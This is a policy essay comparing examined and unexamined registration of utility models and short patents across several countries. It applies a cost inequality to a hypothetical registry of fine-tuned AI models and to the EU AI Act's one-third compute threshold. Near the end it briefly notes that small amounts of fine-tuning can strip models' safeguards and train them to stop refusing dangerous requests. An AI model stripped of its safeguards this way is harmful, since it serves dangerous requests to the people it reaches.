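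German utility-model law excludes processes and computer programs as such. A modifier could try claiming a machine instead, such as an egg-sorting camera with a chip that runs a model fine-tuned to spot cracked shells. The office might well register the camera, since it wouldn't examine the claim's merits. But the right would cover the camera and not the weights, so it wouldn't stop anyone from using the same model in another product. If a rival challenged the registration, the camera would also have to meet the patent standard for inventive step.

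Australia's old system would have been the most permissive. Software developers told the Advisory Council about innovation patents on "computational ideas", such as ways of storing video in less space. They said small firms build new programs by recombining existing ideas and can't search thousands of patents for each one. The council agreed, noting that copyright already protects the code, where most of the investment goes. It recommended excluding all methods and processes from innovation patents. It also recommended excluding "systems", because a lawyer could easily rewrite a claim to a method as a claim to a system.

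A fine-tuned model would also have passed the *Delnorth* test easily. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on its own contracts, the new weights make a real difference to how the model drafts compared with the base model. That change would count as an innovative step, even though thousands of firms could do the same with their own files. An examiner applying the patent standard would almost certainly call it obvious.

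## What happened when countries dropped or restored examination

Several countries have switched from examining small inventions before registration to examining them afterwards, and some have switched back. Comparing filings before and after each switch gives some idea of how examination affects a register. The comparison is rough because governments usually made other changes at the same time, often to how long the right lasted or how inventive a product had to be. China also stopped paying people to file.

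### Japan stops examining in 1994

For most of the twentieth century, applicants in Japan filed more utility-model applications than patent applications. Kumagai (2006), in *Outline of Utility Model System*, gives the 1906 totals as 7,952 utility-model applications and 4,509 patent applications. Patent applications didn't overtake utility-model applications until 1981. Examiners had to check both, and critics complained that utility models were delaying the examination of more important patents.

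The government first tried to lighten this work in 1965. Under its bill, the office would have published each application three months after filing. The public would then have had three months to send in reasons for refusing it, free and informally. Examiners would have looked closely only at applications that drew such submissions. The bill lapsed when parliament ran out of time, so nobody found out whether rivals would have sent in enough information for the scheme to work.

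Japan's utility-model filings were falling anyway, from more than 200,000 applications in 1987 to 77,101 in 1993. Kumagai attributes the fall to Japan's technological progress, which left fewer firms needing a right for modest inventions. In 1987 Japan also improved its rules for putting several claims in one application, which may have reduced the number of applications a firm needed.

An advisory council decided against abolishing the utility model because people were still filing about 100,000 applications a year. It recommended dropping examination instead, since many of the products had short commercial lives and needed protection sooner than examination allowed. The council discussed making the office confirm that a right was valid before its owner could enforce it, but thought this would defeat the purpose of early protection. It also rejected requiring a search report for every application,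 because many owners never enforced their rights. It settled on the technical opinion, which an owner needs only before enforcing the right.

The reform took effect on 1 January 1994. By 2002 there were slightly more than 8,000 applications a year, about a tenth of the 1993 figure. Filings had already been falling by about 15% a year on average from 1987 to 1993, and they then fell by about 22% a year from 1993 to 2002.

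Japan's reform also weakened the right in other ways. It cut the maximum term from 15 years after filing to six. Owners could still delete claims but could no longer rewrite them, and they became liable for damages if they enforced a right that turned out to be invalid. People who chose not to file after 1994 might have been deterred by the lack of examination, the shorter term or the new liability.

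The legislature tried to fix the system in 2004. It extended the term from six years to ten, partly because the average product's life cycle had turned out to be eight years. It also let owners narrow their claims once and apply for a patent based on a registered utility model. Applications did not recover. Suzuki's totals for 2011 to 2022 average about 6,400 a year, fewer than before the changes. This makes it less likely that the six-year term was the main deterrent.

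### Korea drops examination and brings it back

In July 1999, five years after a similar change in Japan, Korea began registering utility models after checking only their form and a few basic requirements. Filings rose at first. According to Jong's *Utility Models in Korea*, applications had been declining since the mid-1990s, when examination took 37 months. Patent examination took about 19 months in the United States and 24 in Japan and Europe.

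Korea's evaluation report had more force than Japan's. If an examiner found that a registered device was already known or obvious, the office cancelled the registration. Otherwise, it issued a decision to maintain the right, and the owner needed that decision before enforcing the right. According to *Current utility model system*, a page from the Korean Intellectual Property Office, the office's examiners could also request an evaluation. The office could therefore remove a bad registration without waiting for a dispute.

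Applications rose only slightly and began falling again in the fifth year. Korea restored examination for applications filed from October 2006. By then the Korean Intellectual Property Office had shortened the wait for applicants by hiring many more examiners and paying outside searchers to look for earlier technology. The office also complained that people were abusing unexamined registrations, that applicants found the procedure complicated, and that examination had become less efficient.

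Filings then fell faster than before. Korea issued 413,229 utility models from 2000 to 2021, an average of nearly 19,000 a year, but only 1,817 in 2021. Individuals received half of that year's utility models, while companies received 85% of the patents.

Restoring examination also removed the main difference between a utility model and a patent, so the fall in applications may not be due to the examination requirement alone. Jong reports that neither examiners nor judges know how to distinguish the two rights' tests for inventive step. The utility model lasted ten years and the patent twenty, so an inventor who could pass either examination had little reason to choose the weaker right. The government also counted patent applications when it funded and assessed research, which led universities to prefer patents.

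Japan and Korea dropped examination in much the same way, but filings fell in Japan and rose for a time in Korea. One possible reason is that the Korean right lasted ten years and the Japanese one six. Another is that Korean applicants had been waiting longer, so they gained more from quick registration.

### Australia and the Netherlands end their short patents

In May 2001 an Australian patent attorney, John Keogh, applied for an innovation patent on the wheel, which he called a "circular transportation facilitation device", and the office registered it. Rimmer recounts in *Reinventing the Wheel* that Keogh wanted to expose a system in which the office had to "issue a patent for anything". The head of the patent office replied that anyone patenting the wheel would have to make a false claim, which would invalidate the patent. The office later revoked Keogh's patent.

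Australia's earlier short patent, the petty patent, went through examination. The innovation patent, which replaced it, needed examination only if the owner wanted to enforce it. *The economic impact of innovation patents* (Johnson, Mitra-Kahn and colleagues, 2015) compared filings under the two systems. In 2000, the last full year of the petty patent, there were 663 applications, of which 357 became enforceable rights. Applications for innovation patents peaked in 2012 at 1,856, almost three times the 2000 figure, but only 329 became enforceable that year, the most in any year of the new system.

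Australia had also lowered the standard an invention had to meet, extended the maximum term from six years to eight, and allowed five claims instead of three. Any of these changes could have attracted applicants.

Johnson and colleagues did their study for IP Australia, the government's patent office, to find out whether the innovation patent helped small firms. They linked the records of everyone who had applied for a patent, trade mark or similar right from 1990 to 2013 to business and tax data. They compared firms that filed with similar firms that didn't, tracked which firms closed, and counted how often applicants filed again. They couldn't observe what would have happened without innovation patents, so the study is better evidence of who used the system than of its effects.

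Small firms and private inventors filed most of the applications by Australians. Of 9,448 such applicants, 74% filed one innovation patent and never filed another patent of any kind. They left 83% of their applications uncertified, and most let the patent lapse early, although renewal usually cost 110 to 220 Australian dollars a year. Large firms had 44% of their innovation patents certified, compared with 24% for small firms and 11% for private inventors.

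Repeat filing is a doubtful measure of success, since a private inventor may have only one good idea. Comparing innovation patents with ordinary patents is more informative. Among small firms and private inventors, about 2.9% of those who used ordinary patents had filed at least five and had at least one pass examination, compared with 0.4% of those who used innovation patents. But people who can afford an ordinary patent are probably more committed inventors to begin with.

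The results on research spending and survival have a similar weakness. Manufacturers with at least one innovation patent spent an average of $2.6 million more on research than similar firms without patents, but a firm that does more research has more to patent. Firms with uncertified innovation patents were less likely to close, while certified patents made no measurable difference. If the legal right had kept these firms in business, certified patents should have helped more, because only they could be enforced.

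The researchers estimated that the system was worth 10 to 40 million dollars a year. They took a survey in which owners valued their patented inventions and applied American estimates of how much a patent adds to an invention's value. They put the cost of applicants' time at about 11.6 million dollars a year (range 5.8 to 17.3 million). Small firms and private inventors bore about 95% of the domestic cost, while large firms probably received most of the benefit. The typical small applicant seems to have gained less from the system than it cost them, but the ranges overlap too much to show whether users as a whole lost money.

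The estimate also leaves out costs to third parties. A rival who finds an uncertified patent has to guess whether it would pass examination, and the owner is usually better placed to know. The rival might pay a lawyer for an opinion or drop a product that nobody had the right to block. Johnson and colleagues thought these costs probably offset much of the owners' gain, but they had no way to quantify them.

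The study changed the Advisory Council's position. In 2014, after three years of consultation, the council had said it didn't have enough evidence to recommend keeping or abolishing the innovation patent. Within a week of the study's publication in May 2015, it advised the government to consider abolition.

IP Whiteboard's *Too early to pull the plug on innovation patents* (2015), a post on a law firm's blog, objected that the council's one-page statement contained no detailed analysis. The study had found that small firms made little use of the system, but not why. The firms might not have understood it, or might have found filing or enforcement too expensive. The post favoured trying reforms first, including a rule that owners must request examination within three years, which would have shown how much small firms valued an enforceable right. The criticism of the diagnosis is fair, but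 the post offers no evidence that a reformed innovation patent would have led small firms to invent more.

In 2016, the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, also recommended abolishing the innovation patent. Parliament passed the necessary law in February 2020, and the phase-out began in August 2021, according to IP Australia's *Phasing out of the innovation patent system*.

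The Netherlands ended its short patent in 2008, and Belgium followed in 2009. Prud'homme, whom Johnson and colleagues cite, says that uncertainty for other firms was a major factor in both decisions. Before the change, Dutch applicants could choose between a six-year patent without a search of earlier technology and a twenty-year patent with one. After 2008 every applicant needed the search, which gave rivals better information about doubtful patents, but the office still granted a patent even if the search found something identical.

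### Subsidies and abnormal applications in China

China's utility-model boom had much to do with payments and rewards for filing. Yu (2026), in *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents*, describes subsidies and tax incentives that led companies to seek as many patents as possible with little regard for quality. People also filed to improve their performance reviews and promotion prospects. Utility models suited these purposes because they were cheap and nobody examined them in depth. An engineer could register a slightly altered wrench without ever making it, collect a subsidy and list the registration in a job application.

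A survey for 2021 found that about 40% of granted Chinese utility models were not in use. Some may have protected products still in development or kept rivals out of a market, so the figure doesn't measure how many were worthless. Still, because utility models are meant to protect practical improvements, it suggests that many owners wanted the registration for something other than selling a product.

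The patent office began acting against "abnormal" applications in 2007. It first defined these as many obviously similar applications from the same applicant, or applications that obviously copied existing technology. In 2010 new rules required examiners to refuse utility models that clearly weren't new. But examiners weren't allowed to search for earlier technology, so they could refuse a utility model on this ground only if they already knew of the technology. In 2013 the office let them search when an application looked abnormal.

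Further rules followed in 2017 and 2021. Applications still reached 3,184,652 in 2024, according to CNIPA's statistical yearbook, *2024知识产权统计年报*. At the end of that year, more than 11.6 million utility models were in force.

The government was also reducing the rewards for patenting. By January 2022 the patent office had announced that support for granted patents would fall by at least 25 percentage points a year and end by 2025. A deputy head of the office said at a press conference in January 2026, reported by China IP Law Update, that nine government departments had told institutions not to use patent counts as a main criterion for job evaluations, project reviews or university assessments. The office had also encouraged universities to assess inventions before filing and had joined the police in a campaign against dishonest patent agencies.

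Since 20 January 2024, examiners have also been able to refuse a utility model that obviously lacks inventiveness. This is not full substantive examination, because examiners can rely on the information they already have about earlier technology. Yu warns that overly strict screening would erase the difference between a utility model and an invention patent, and expects the office to keep adjusting the screening.

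Grants had already been falling for two years when the screen began:

| Year | Utility models granted | Change from previous year | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,119,990 | | New measures against abnormal filings |
| 2022 | about 2.8 million | about −10% | Subsidy cuts under way |
| 2023 | about 2.1 million | −25% | Subsidy cuts continue |
| 2024 | 2,009,657 | −4% | Screen begins in January |
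| 2025 | 1,461,369 | −27% | Deadline for ending subsidies for grants |

The 2021 peak comes from National Law Review, and the last two totals come from China IP Law Update. The 2022 and 2023 figures are calculated backward from the later percentage changes.

### How much of China's fall the screen explains

The screen can't have caused the 25% fall in 2023, because it didn't exist yet. There isn't much sign of an effect in its first year either. National Law Review's *Chinese utility model grants continue slide first half 2024* (2024) reports 966,514 grants in the first half of 2024, 12% fewer than a year earlier. Together with the annual totals, this implies that grants in the second half of 2024 were about 5% higher than in the second half of 2023. If examiners had applied the screen strictly from the start, grants should have kept falling.

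The fall in 2025 is easier to attribute to the screen, though it had other causes too. Applications fell by 17% that year and grants by 27%, so fewer applications can't explain the entire drop in grants. In 2024 the office granted 63 utility models for every 100 applications it received. At the same rate it would have granted about 1.67 million in 2025, some 210,000 more than it did. The true gap may be larger, because some of the 2025 grants came from applications filed in 2024, when more were filed.

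Examiners applying the screen may have refused many of those missing 210,000. But applicants may also have withdrawn applications after the office challenged them as abnormal, or abandoned them once nobody would pay them for a grant. The screen could also have reduced filings, if agents told clients that weak applications would now fail, so the fall in applications can't be attributed entirely to the end of the subsidies either.

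Other kinds of patent offer a partial check on the screen's effect, because it applied only to utility models. Grants of invention patents, which had always required full examination, fell by 28.75% in the first half of 2025. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Chinese invention patent grants down almost 29 in first half of 2025* (2025) suggests the end of subsidies and the crackdown on abnormal filings as possible reasons. On these figures alone, the whole patent system seemed to be shrinking, and the screen seemed to explain little of the decline in utility models.

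In the second half of 2025, by contrast, grants of invention patents rose by about 18% from a year earlier, while grants of utility models fell by about 32%, based on subtracting the half-year figures from the annual totals. The screen is an obvious possible reason that only utility models fell. A national plan had set the end of 2025 as the deadline for introducing it, and examiners may have been applying it more widely by then. Applicants may also have been shifting toward invention patents. China IP Law Update reports that applications for invention patents rose by 5.43% in 2025 while those for utility models fell.

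Design patents, which protect the appearance of products, don't fit either explanation well. Examiners had begun checking whether new designs clearly differed from existing ones, and the end of subsidies applied to designs too, yet design grants rose by 3.56%.

The screen probably contributed to the 2025 fall, but these figures can't show whether its share was a tenth or a half. The patent office could settle much of the question by publishing how many applications it refused for obvious lack of inventiveness and how many were rejected or withdrawn as abnormal.

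China's experience also matters for an AI registry that gives modifiers no exclusive right. If registering a model helped a company win a public contract or a researcher get promoted, people would have a reason to register trivial modifications.

### American patents without examination

Unexamined patents caused similar trouble in the early United States, which had no comparable subsidies. Under the first American patent law, passed in 1790, the secretary of state, the secretary of war and the attorney general judged applications themselves. They had little time for the work and granted only 57 patents in three years.

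In 1793 the US Congress replaced patent examination with registration. An inventor swore that the invention was original, paid 30 dollars and filed a description, with drawings or a model where needed. The government issued the patent without judging whether the invention was new and left disputes to the courts. Because this was a full patent lasting 14 years, a worthless one could do more harm than a worthless utility model can today.

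By 1836 a Senate committee under John Ruggles of Maine had concluded that many of these patents were worthless and conflicted with one another, and that lawsuits were multiplying. It also described a fraud that the system made easy. People copied machines from the patent office's model room, made slight changes and patented the copies. They then travelled around selling local rights to buyers who couldn't tell that the patents were worthless.

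Congress restored examination in July 1836 and created a patent office with professional examiners. Grants fell from about 750 in 1835 to about 430 in 1837. The examiners presumably refused some applications that would previously have succeeded, but a fire also destroyed the office's records and models in December 1836, and a financial panic struck in 1837. These events make it hard to tell how much of the fall was due to examination. The committee's account of the frauds is clearer evidence of why Congress acted.

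### What filing counts can show about cause

Governments often changed examination in response to existing trends in filings. Japan and Korea dropped it when applications were already falling, and China tightened its checks after a boom. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have shown a change even if the reform had no effect. Japan's filings would probably have kept falling after 1994 under the old rules, though perhaps more slowly.

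Filing counts are also a poor measure of a register's quality. When Chinese grants fell by 548,288 in 2025, the missing registrations could have been for copied wrenches, or for modest improvements whose inventors no longer thought it worth applying. The public would gain from losing the copies but not from losing the improvements, and the annual total would be the same in either case.

After Japan dropped examination, applications fell by about 90% in nine years, so dropping it doesn't always bring a surge. Letting examiners refuse obvious copies didn't prevent a surge after 2010 in China, where people were paid to file. Filings seem to depend heavily on what a registration is worth to the applicant and what else is available. That explanation fits Korea after 2006, when a patent offered twice the protection for a similar examination, but it was drawn in hindsight from a handful of countries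 and nobody has tested it.

A patent office could get much better evidence by applying a new check to a randomly chosen half of its applications for a year and keeping the other half under the old rules. Both groups would face the same subsidies and economy, so a difference in refusals or later challenges would show the check's effect. It would be harder to measure how many people the check had discouraged from filing, because applicants wouldn't know in advance which half they would be in.

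## When examining later costs less than examining first

A check that keeps worthless inventions off a register may still cost more than it saves. The best-known version of this argument concerns American patents, all of which go through substantive examination. Critics of the US patent office were demanding that examiners spend longer on each application. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Lemley (2001) concluded that examiners shouldn't, because so few patents ever matter to anyone except their owners. Economists use "rational ignorance" to mean not finding something out because the answer would cost more than it's worth.

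### Few patents ever matter

When Lemley wrote, an examiner spent about 18 hours on an application over two to three years, including reading it, searching for earlier technology and arguing with the applicant's lawyer. Many mistakes got through, and when courts ruled on a patent's validity, they found it invalid 46% of the time.

The patent office issued about 150,000 patents a year, and owners sued to enforce at most 2,000. Lemley estimated that no more than 2% of patents ever led to a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2% to a trial. He put the share that were either litigated or licensed for payment at about 5%, but admitted this was a guess. Owners let nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early by not paying the renewal fees. Some owners had only wanted a patent to impress investors or to have something to trade if a competitor sued.

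Lemley then worked out what would happen if examiners spent 36 hours on each application. He assumed that a typical application would cost $30,000 instead of $20,000, mostly in lawyers' fees, and that the numbers of applications and patents would both fall by 10%. The total cost of obtaining patents would rise by $1.52 billion a year. Litigation and licensing cost about $2.62 billion a year, so having 10% fewer patents would save $262 million a year, about a sixth of the added cost.

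The result held when he changed his assumptions. If owners licensed 15% of patents and each licence cost more to negotiate, the saving would be $476 million. If the extra hours caught every patent that a court would have struck down, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the hours would cost. He also thought better examination could prevent at most $443 million in payments by firms that license a bad patent because fighting it would cost more.

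Lemley had shown that more examination was a poor investment, but he didn't want to abolish examination altogether. Nobody knew how many spurious applications would arrive if the office stopped checking, and examiners also make applicants narrow claims that would otherwise cover whole industries. He was more sympathetic to registering patents first and examining them only if the owner wanted to enforce them, as Korea did with utility models after 1999 and Australia did with innovation patents. Owners reveal which patents matter by paying to have them examined, so the office can spend its time on those.

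### Kieff's registration model

*Law and Economics of Present Patent-Obtaining Rules* (Kieff, 2003) argues for registration alone. In its hypothetical system, the patent office would publish applications without examining them and might charge about $1,000 to discourage junk applications. Courts would no longer apply the current strong presumption that patents are valid.

Lemley argued that examining later costs less in total, because most of the money spent on examination goes to patents that never matter. Kieff argued that later examination is cheaper even for a single patent that does matter, because the best evidence is usually in private hands. For example, a firm that sold the same device ten years earlier has the invoices on file. An examiner would have to find them without knowing the firm exists, but the firm will produce them itself once someone sues it.

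Lawsuits are an expensive way to bring out this evidence. In 1999 Amazon sued the online bookseller Barnesandnoble.com over a patent on buying with one click. Kieff estimated that Barnesandnoble.com spent more than $1 million on its defence in the first seven weeks, and probably as much again to overturn an early order against it. A smaller shop might have added a second click to its checkout instead of challenging the patent.

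Kieff wanted to move more of this cost to owners. Before suing, they would need a sound legal opinion that their patent was valid, and courts could penalise them for suing without one. Japan's rule has a similar effect, because Sato must compensate Mori for carelessly enforcing an invalid right. Kieff notes that the American registration system of 1793 to 1836 had no such safeguards, so its failure is weaker evidence against his model than it seems. But he had no data on how his system would perform, and he left its costs to later research.

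### What more examination time would buy

Lemley had to guess how many patents examiners would refuse if they had more time. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated the number from 3.9 million applications. American examiners get less time per application after a promotion. An examiner of AI inventions, for example, gets about 45 hours on a low pay grade and 23 on a high one. So the researchers compared the same examiners before and after promotion, allowing for experience, and found that they granted more patents when they had less time.

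The additional patents also seemed to be worse. Frakes and Wasserman looked at American patents whose owners had applied for the same protection in Europe and Japan. The European and Japanese offices were about seven percentage points less likely to accept patents granted by the highest-grade American examiners than patents granted by the lowest-grade ones.

Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would reduce the number of patents by 27% and patent lawsuits by 44%. The additional staff would cost the patent office $660 million a year. They put the savings at $904 million: $491 million in court costs, $112 million in challenges before the office's own tribunal, and $301 million in applicants' legal fees. Those fees would fall because a more careful first review leads to fewer rounds of argument.

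The court and tribunal savings come to $603 million, which is $57 million less than the cost, so the rest has to come from the $301 million in lower fees. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal academics discuss new scholarship, questions whether longer examination would shorten the exchanges with applicants and whether the office could hire enough good examiners. The conclusion would still hold if the fee estimate were much too high, but not if Lemley was right that applicants' costs would rise by half. Frakes and Wasserman have the better evidence, since they measured how many rounds of argument examiners went through at different grades, while Lemley assumed the increase.

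Their estimate also weakens Lemley's calculation. If longer examination stopped 27% of patents instead of 10%, his method would give savings of about $707 million in litigation and licensing and up to $1.2 billion in payments for bad patents, which together exceed the $1.52 billion cost. The $1.2 billion is a high estimate because it assumes that half of all licences and settlements are payments for bad patents. If only a quarter were, longer examination would again cost more than it saved.

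Frakes and Wasserman compared 19 hours of examination with 38, so they didn't test registration either. If the later hours are worth paying for, the earlier ones probably are too, since an examiner is likely to find the most obvious documents first. Schankerman and Schuett built an economic model that can compare the American system with registration alone. VoxEU's *Patent screening innovation and welfare*, an article about the model, reports that a registration-only system would lower welfare by 6.7% compared with the current system and be worse than having no patents. Firms challenge a patent only when they expect to gain from it, so even courts that made no mistakes would leave many bad patents in force.

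That is a simulation of full patents. A bad utility model tends to do less damage than a bad patent because it expires sooner and usually covers a smaller invention, so registration without examination could make sense for utility models even if it would be a mistake for patents.

### The argument as an inequality

The same comparison works for any registry. Registering first is cheaper when

**q·k + w·h < c**

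Here c is the cost of examining one entry at filing, q is the share of entries that someone later disputes, and k is the cost of testing a disputed entry. The variable w is the share of entries that cause harm an examination would have prevented, and h is the cost of that harm.

Suppose that examining a modified AI model costs $5,000, people dispute 2% of entries, testing a disputed model costs $100,000, and a harmful model does $1 million of damage. These numbers are illustrative, and no registry has measured them. Later testing then costs an average of $2,000 per entry (2% of $100,000), which leaves $3,000 of the $5,000 to cover harm. Dividing $3,000 by $1 million gives a limit for w of 0.3%.

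For a registry with 10,000 entries, examining everything would cost $50 million, while testing only the 200 disputed models would cost $20 million. Registering first would therefore save $30 million on examination. If each harmful model that an examiner would have stopped does $1 million of damage, registering first is cheaper overall as long as fewer than 30 such models get through.

The inequality leaves out disputes over entries that have passed examination, but some would occur in practice. If examination prevented only half of the disputes, registering first would add $1,000 per entry in later testing instead of $2,000, and the limit for w would rise to 0.4%. The value of c should also include the cost of waiting for examination. If a three-month queue cost each modifier another $5,000 in lost business, the limit in the original example would rise to 0.8%.

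Better examination raises w, the share of all models that are harmful and that examiners would catch. Suppose 1% of models would each do $1 million of damage. If examiners caught one in five of them, w would be 0.2% and registering first would be cheaper. If they caught half, w would be 0.5% and examining first would be cheaper. Better tests strengthen the case for examining early, but examination does not stop people who intend harm and never file.

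The formula also gives each dollar of loss the same weight, whoever bears it. Lemley noted that applicants pay for examination, while litigation also costs the firms they later accuse of infringement and, indirectly, the public. With modified models, the modifier would save the examination fee, while others might suffer the harm. A legislature could therefore reasonably require examination first even when registering first would be slightly cheaper overall.

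### Recognising the models that matter

Registering first works best when an office can tell which entries matter before they do much damage. An office has plenty of time to do this with patents. According to Lemley, courts took an average of 8.6 years after a patent was granted to reach a final decision on its validity, but many AI models will be out of use in far less time.

An office may be able to recognise important entries much earlier. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) found that drug patents that later led to lawsuits already looked different from others during examination. But among the patents that reached court, the valid and invalid ones looked much alike. An office could use such signs to choose which entries to examine more closely, but not to predict the results.

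The initial registration form for a modified model could show the base model, the intended use and whether the modifier plans to publish the weights. Download counts would later show how widely people use the model, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Fifty people could do serious damage with a model that writes malicious software, whereas an adapter that corrects spelling could be harmless even with a million downloads. Popularity matters more for utility models, because a right that its owner never enforces hinders few people.

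### When nobody objects

The inequality can make a registry look cheaper when people simply stop disputing entries. Then q falls, and so does the cost of later testing, but the faulty models are still in use. In the example, each dispute that doesn't happen saves $100,000. These savings outweigh the added harm only if fewer than one in ten of the missing disputes would have prevented $1 million of harm.

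People don't reliably challenge patents, even though money is at stake. The blog post *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes Farrell and Merges, who argued that a patent's owner often has much more to gain from a lawsuit than the challenger does. Someone harmed by a modified model may have even less reason to object, or may not know which model was responsible.

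### Weights that nobody can recall

Cancelling a utility model ends the right. If Sato loses her registration, Mori can put his clips back in the shops the next day, and money can make up for the sales he lost over the summer.

A modified model that runs only on its operator's computers is similar in one respect, because the operator can switch it off or go back to an earlier version. But once a model's weights are published, striking out its registry entry and deleting the file from a hosting site don't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Nobody has a complete list of those people, and they can run the model offline, merge it with another model or upload it again under a new name.

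This can change h a great deal. Suppose a faulty model does $50,000 of damage a month. If its operator switches it off after two months, the damage is $100,000, and the limit for w is 3%. If copies of its weights stay in use for five years, the damage is $3 million and the limit falls to 0.1%. The $3 million figure is probably too high for most models, since people would move to newer ones, but the difference would still be large.

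Examining a model after release still has some value if the harm is accidental. A hospital that learns its model misreads certain scans will want to stop using it, so a warning in the registry could help. A warning won't deter someone who wants a model because it gives dangerous instructions, and might even help them find it. Such models have to be examined before their weights are public.

Blocking access to a harmful modified model may achieve little if the base model is already public. Researchers have removed models' safeguards with small amounts of fine-tuning, so someone who can't download the modified model may be able to make a similar one. A comparison of examining first and examining later should therefore count only the harm that the modified model adds to what the base model already makes possible.

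### Which models fall on each side

Keeping the other numbers the same and changing h shows how much the answer depends on the possible damage:

| Harm from one bad model | Limit for w | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30% | An adapter that writes a shop's product descriptions |
| $100,000 | 3% | A model that drafts contracts for one law firm |
| $1 million | 0.3% | A model that answers a bank's customers |
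| $100 million | 0.003% | A model that suggests drug doses in many hospitals |
| $10 billion | 0.00003% | Published weights that help someone make a biological weapon |

Registering the shop's adapter first almost certainly costs less than examining it first, since nearly a third of such adapters would have to cause preventable harm before examination was worth its cost. The same is probably true of the law firm's model. The bank's model is a close call. For the hospital model, registering first costs less only if fewer than about one in 33,000 such models cause harm that an examiner would have prevented, and nobody could be confident of that in advance.

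Tracking registered models wouldn't settle the matter quickly either. If a registry followed 1,000 models and found no preventable harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below 0.003%, it would need about 100,000 harmless hospital models. For the last row of the table, where a single failure would be a catastrophe, it would need about 10 million.

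The office could register most models after a formality check and reserve examination before release for the few that could do great or irreversible harm. If those made up 2% of entries and a thorough examination cost $50,000, examination would cost an average of $1,000 per entry, a fifth of what it would cost to give every model the $5,000 examination. The saving depends on sorting the models correctly at filing, when the office may know little about a model beyond what the modifier wrote on the form.

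## Which changes to an AI model should need an entry

Even a registry that accepts entries without examining them needs a rule about which changes people have to report. If every adjustment counted, a shop that retrained its product-description adapter every week would file 52 entries a year. A rule that covered only very large changes would miss most of the modified models in use.

The main reason to want an entry for a modified AI model is that the change might harm someone. Patent examiners have long experience of judging how far one thing differs from another, but they look for an inventive step, which measures merit rather than risk. Sato's spring catch might be too small an advance to deserve a right, and nobody is hurt if it stays off the register. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes no ingenuity, but it may be the change that most needs an entry.

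Someone who must register a modified model will play down how much they changed it, whereas an inventor registering a clip exaggerates how new it is.

### The one-third rule

The European Union has drawn a line between large and small modifications. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider.

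Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training (measured in FLOP), as an indicator. A modification counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

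If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one that doesn't. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as its indicator that a model is general-purpose.

The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model noticeably and to involve a lot of new data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission also thinks the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would alter that risk. The Commission chose a relative threshold because processing the same new data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for people who modify large models.

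A modifier whose change meets the criterion must document the change, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. These duties don't extend to the original training. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and call it "primarily forward-looking".

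These rules determine who takes on a provider's duties. They don't create a public registry of modified models, though a registry could use the same criteria for who has to file.

The one-third rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary by a University of Trento researcher, last updated in May 2026, gives the same threshold and fallback values and dates the guidelines' adoption to November 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's review of that summer's amendments and guidance, mentions no change to the rule. However, it dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, which could be a mistake or a sign that the Commission reissued them.

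The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that until then the office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

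### A 70-billion-parameter example

For the most common kind of language model, BioDiritto gives the guidelines' approximation of training compute:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

P is the number of parameters, essentially the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

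Suppose a law firm fine-tunes this model on 10 million tokens of its own contracts, roughly as much text as 75 novels. The formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. On chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $6, while reaching the threshold would cost about $2.9 million.

The parameter count is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. For ordinary fine-tuning, the modifier exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion. Tokens are counted each time the model trains on them, so training on the same contracts twice doubles their count. The content of the data doesn't matter, so 10 million tokens of contracts count the same as 10 million tokens of instructions for making explosives.

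If the law firm could not know or estimate the original compute, the fallback would set its threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP. That is 63 times lower than the real threshold, and the firm would cross it at about 79 billion tokens. For a model above the relevant cut-off, the fallback is always lower than a third of the true figure. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore makes its customers more likely to become providers. An AI registry could avoid this by asking for the training compute in the base model's entry.

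Several firms can also modify a model in turn without any of them crossing the threshold, even if their combined compute exceeds it. Suppose five firms modify the 70-billion-parameter model in turn, each using 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they use 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the original training used. But if each firm compares only its own work with the original model, none of them crosses the threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Later fine-tuning by the original developer doesn't normally create a new model either, because the Commission treats it as part of the same model's lifecycle.

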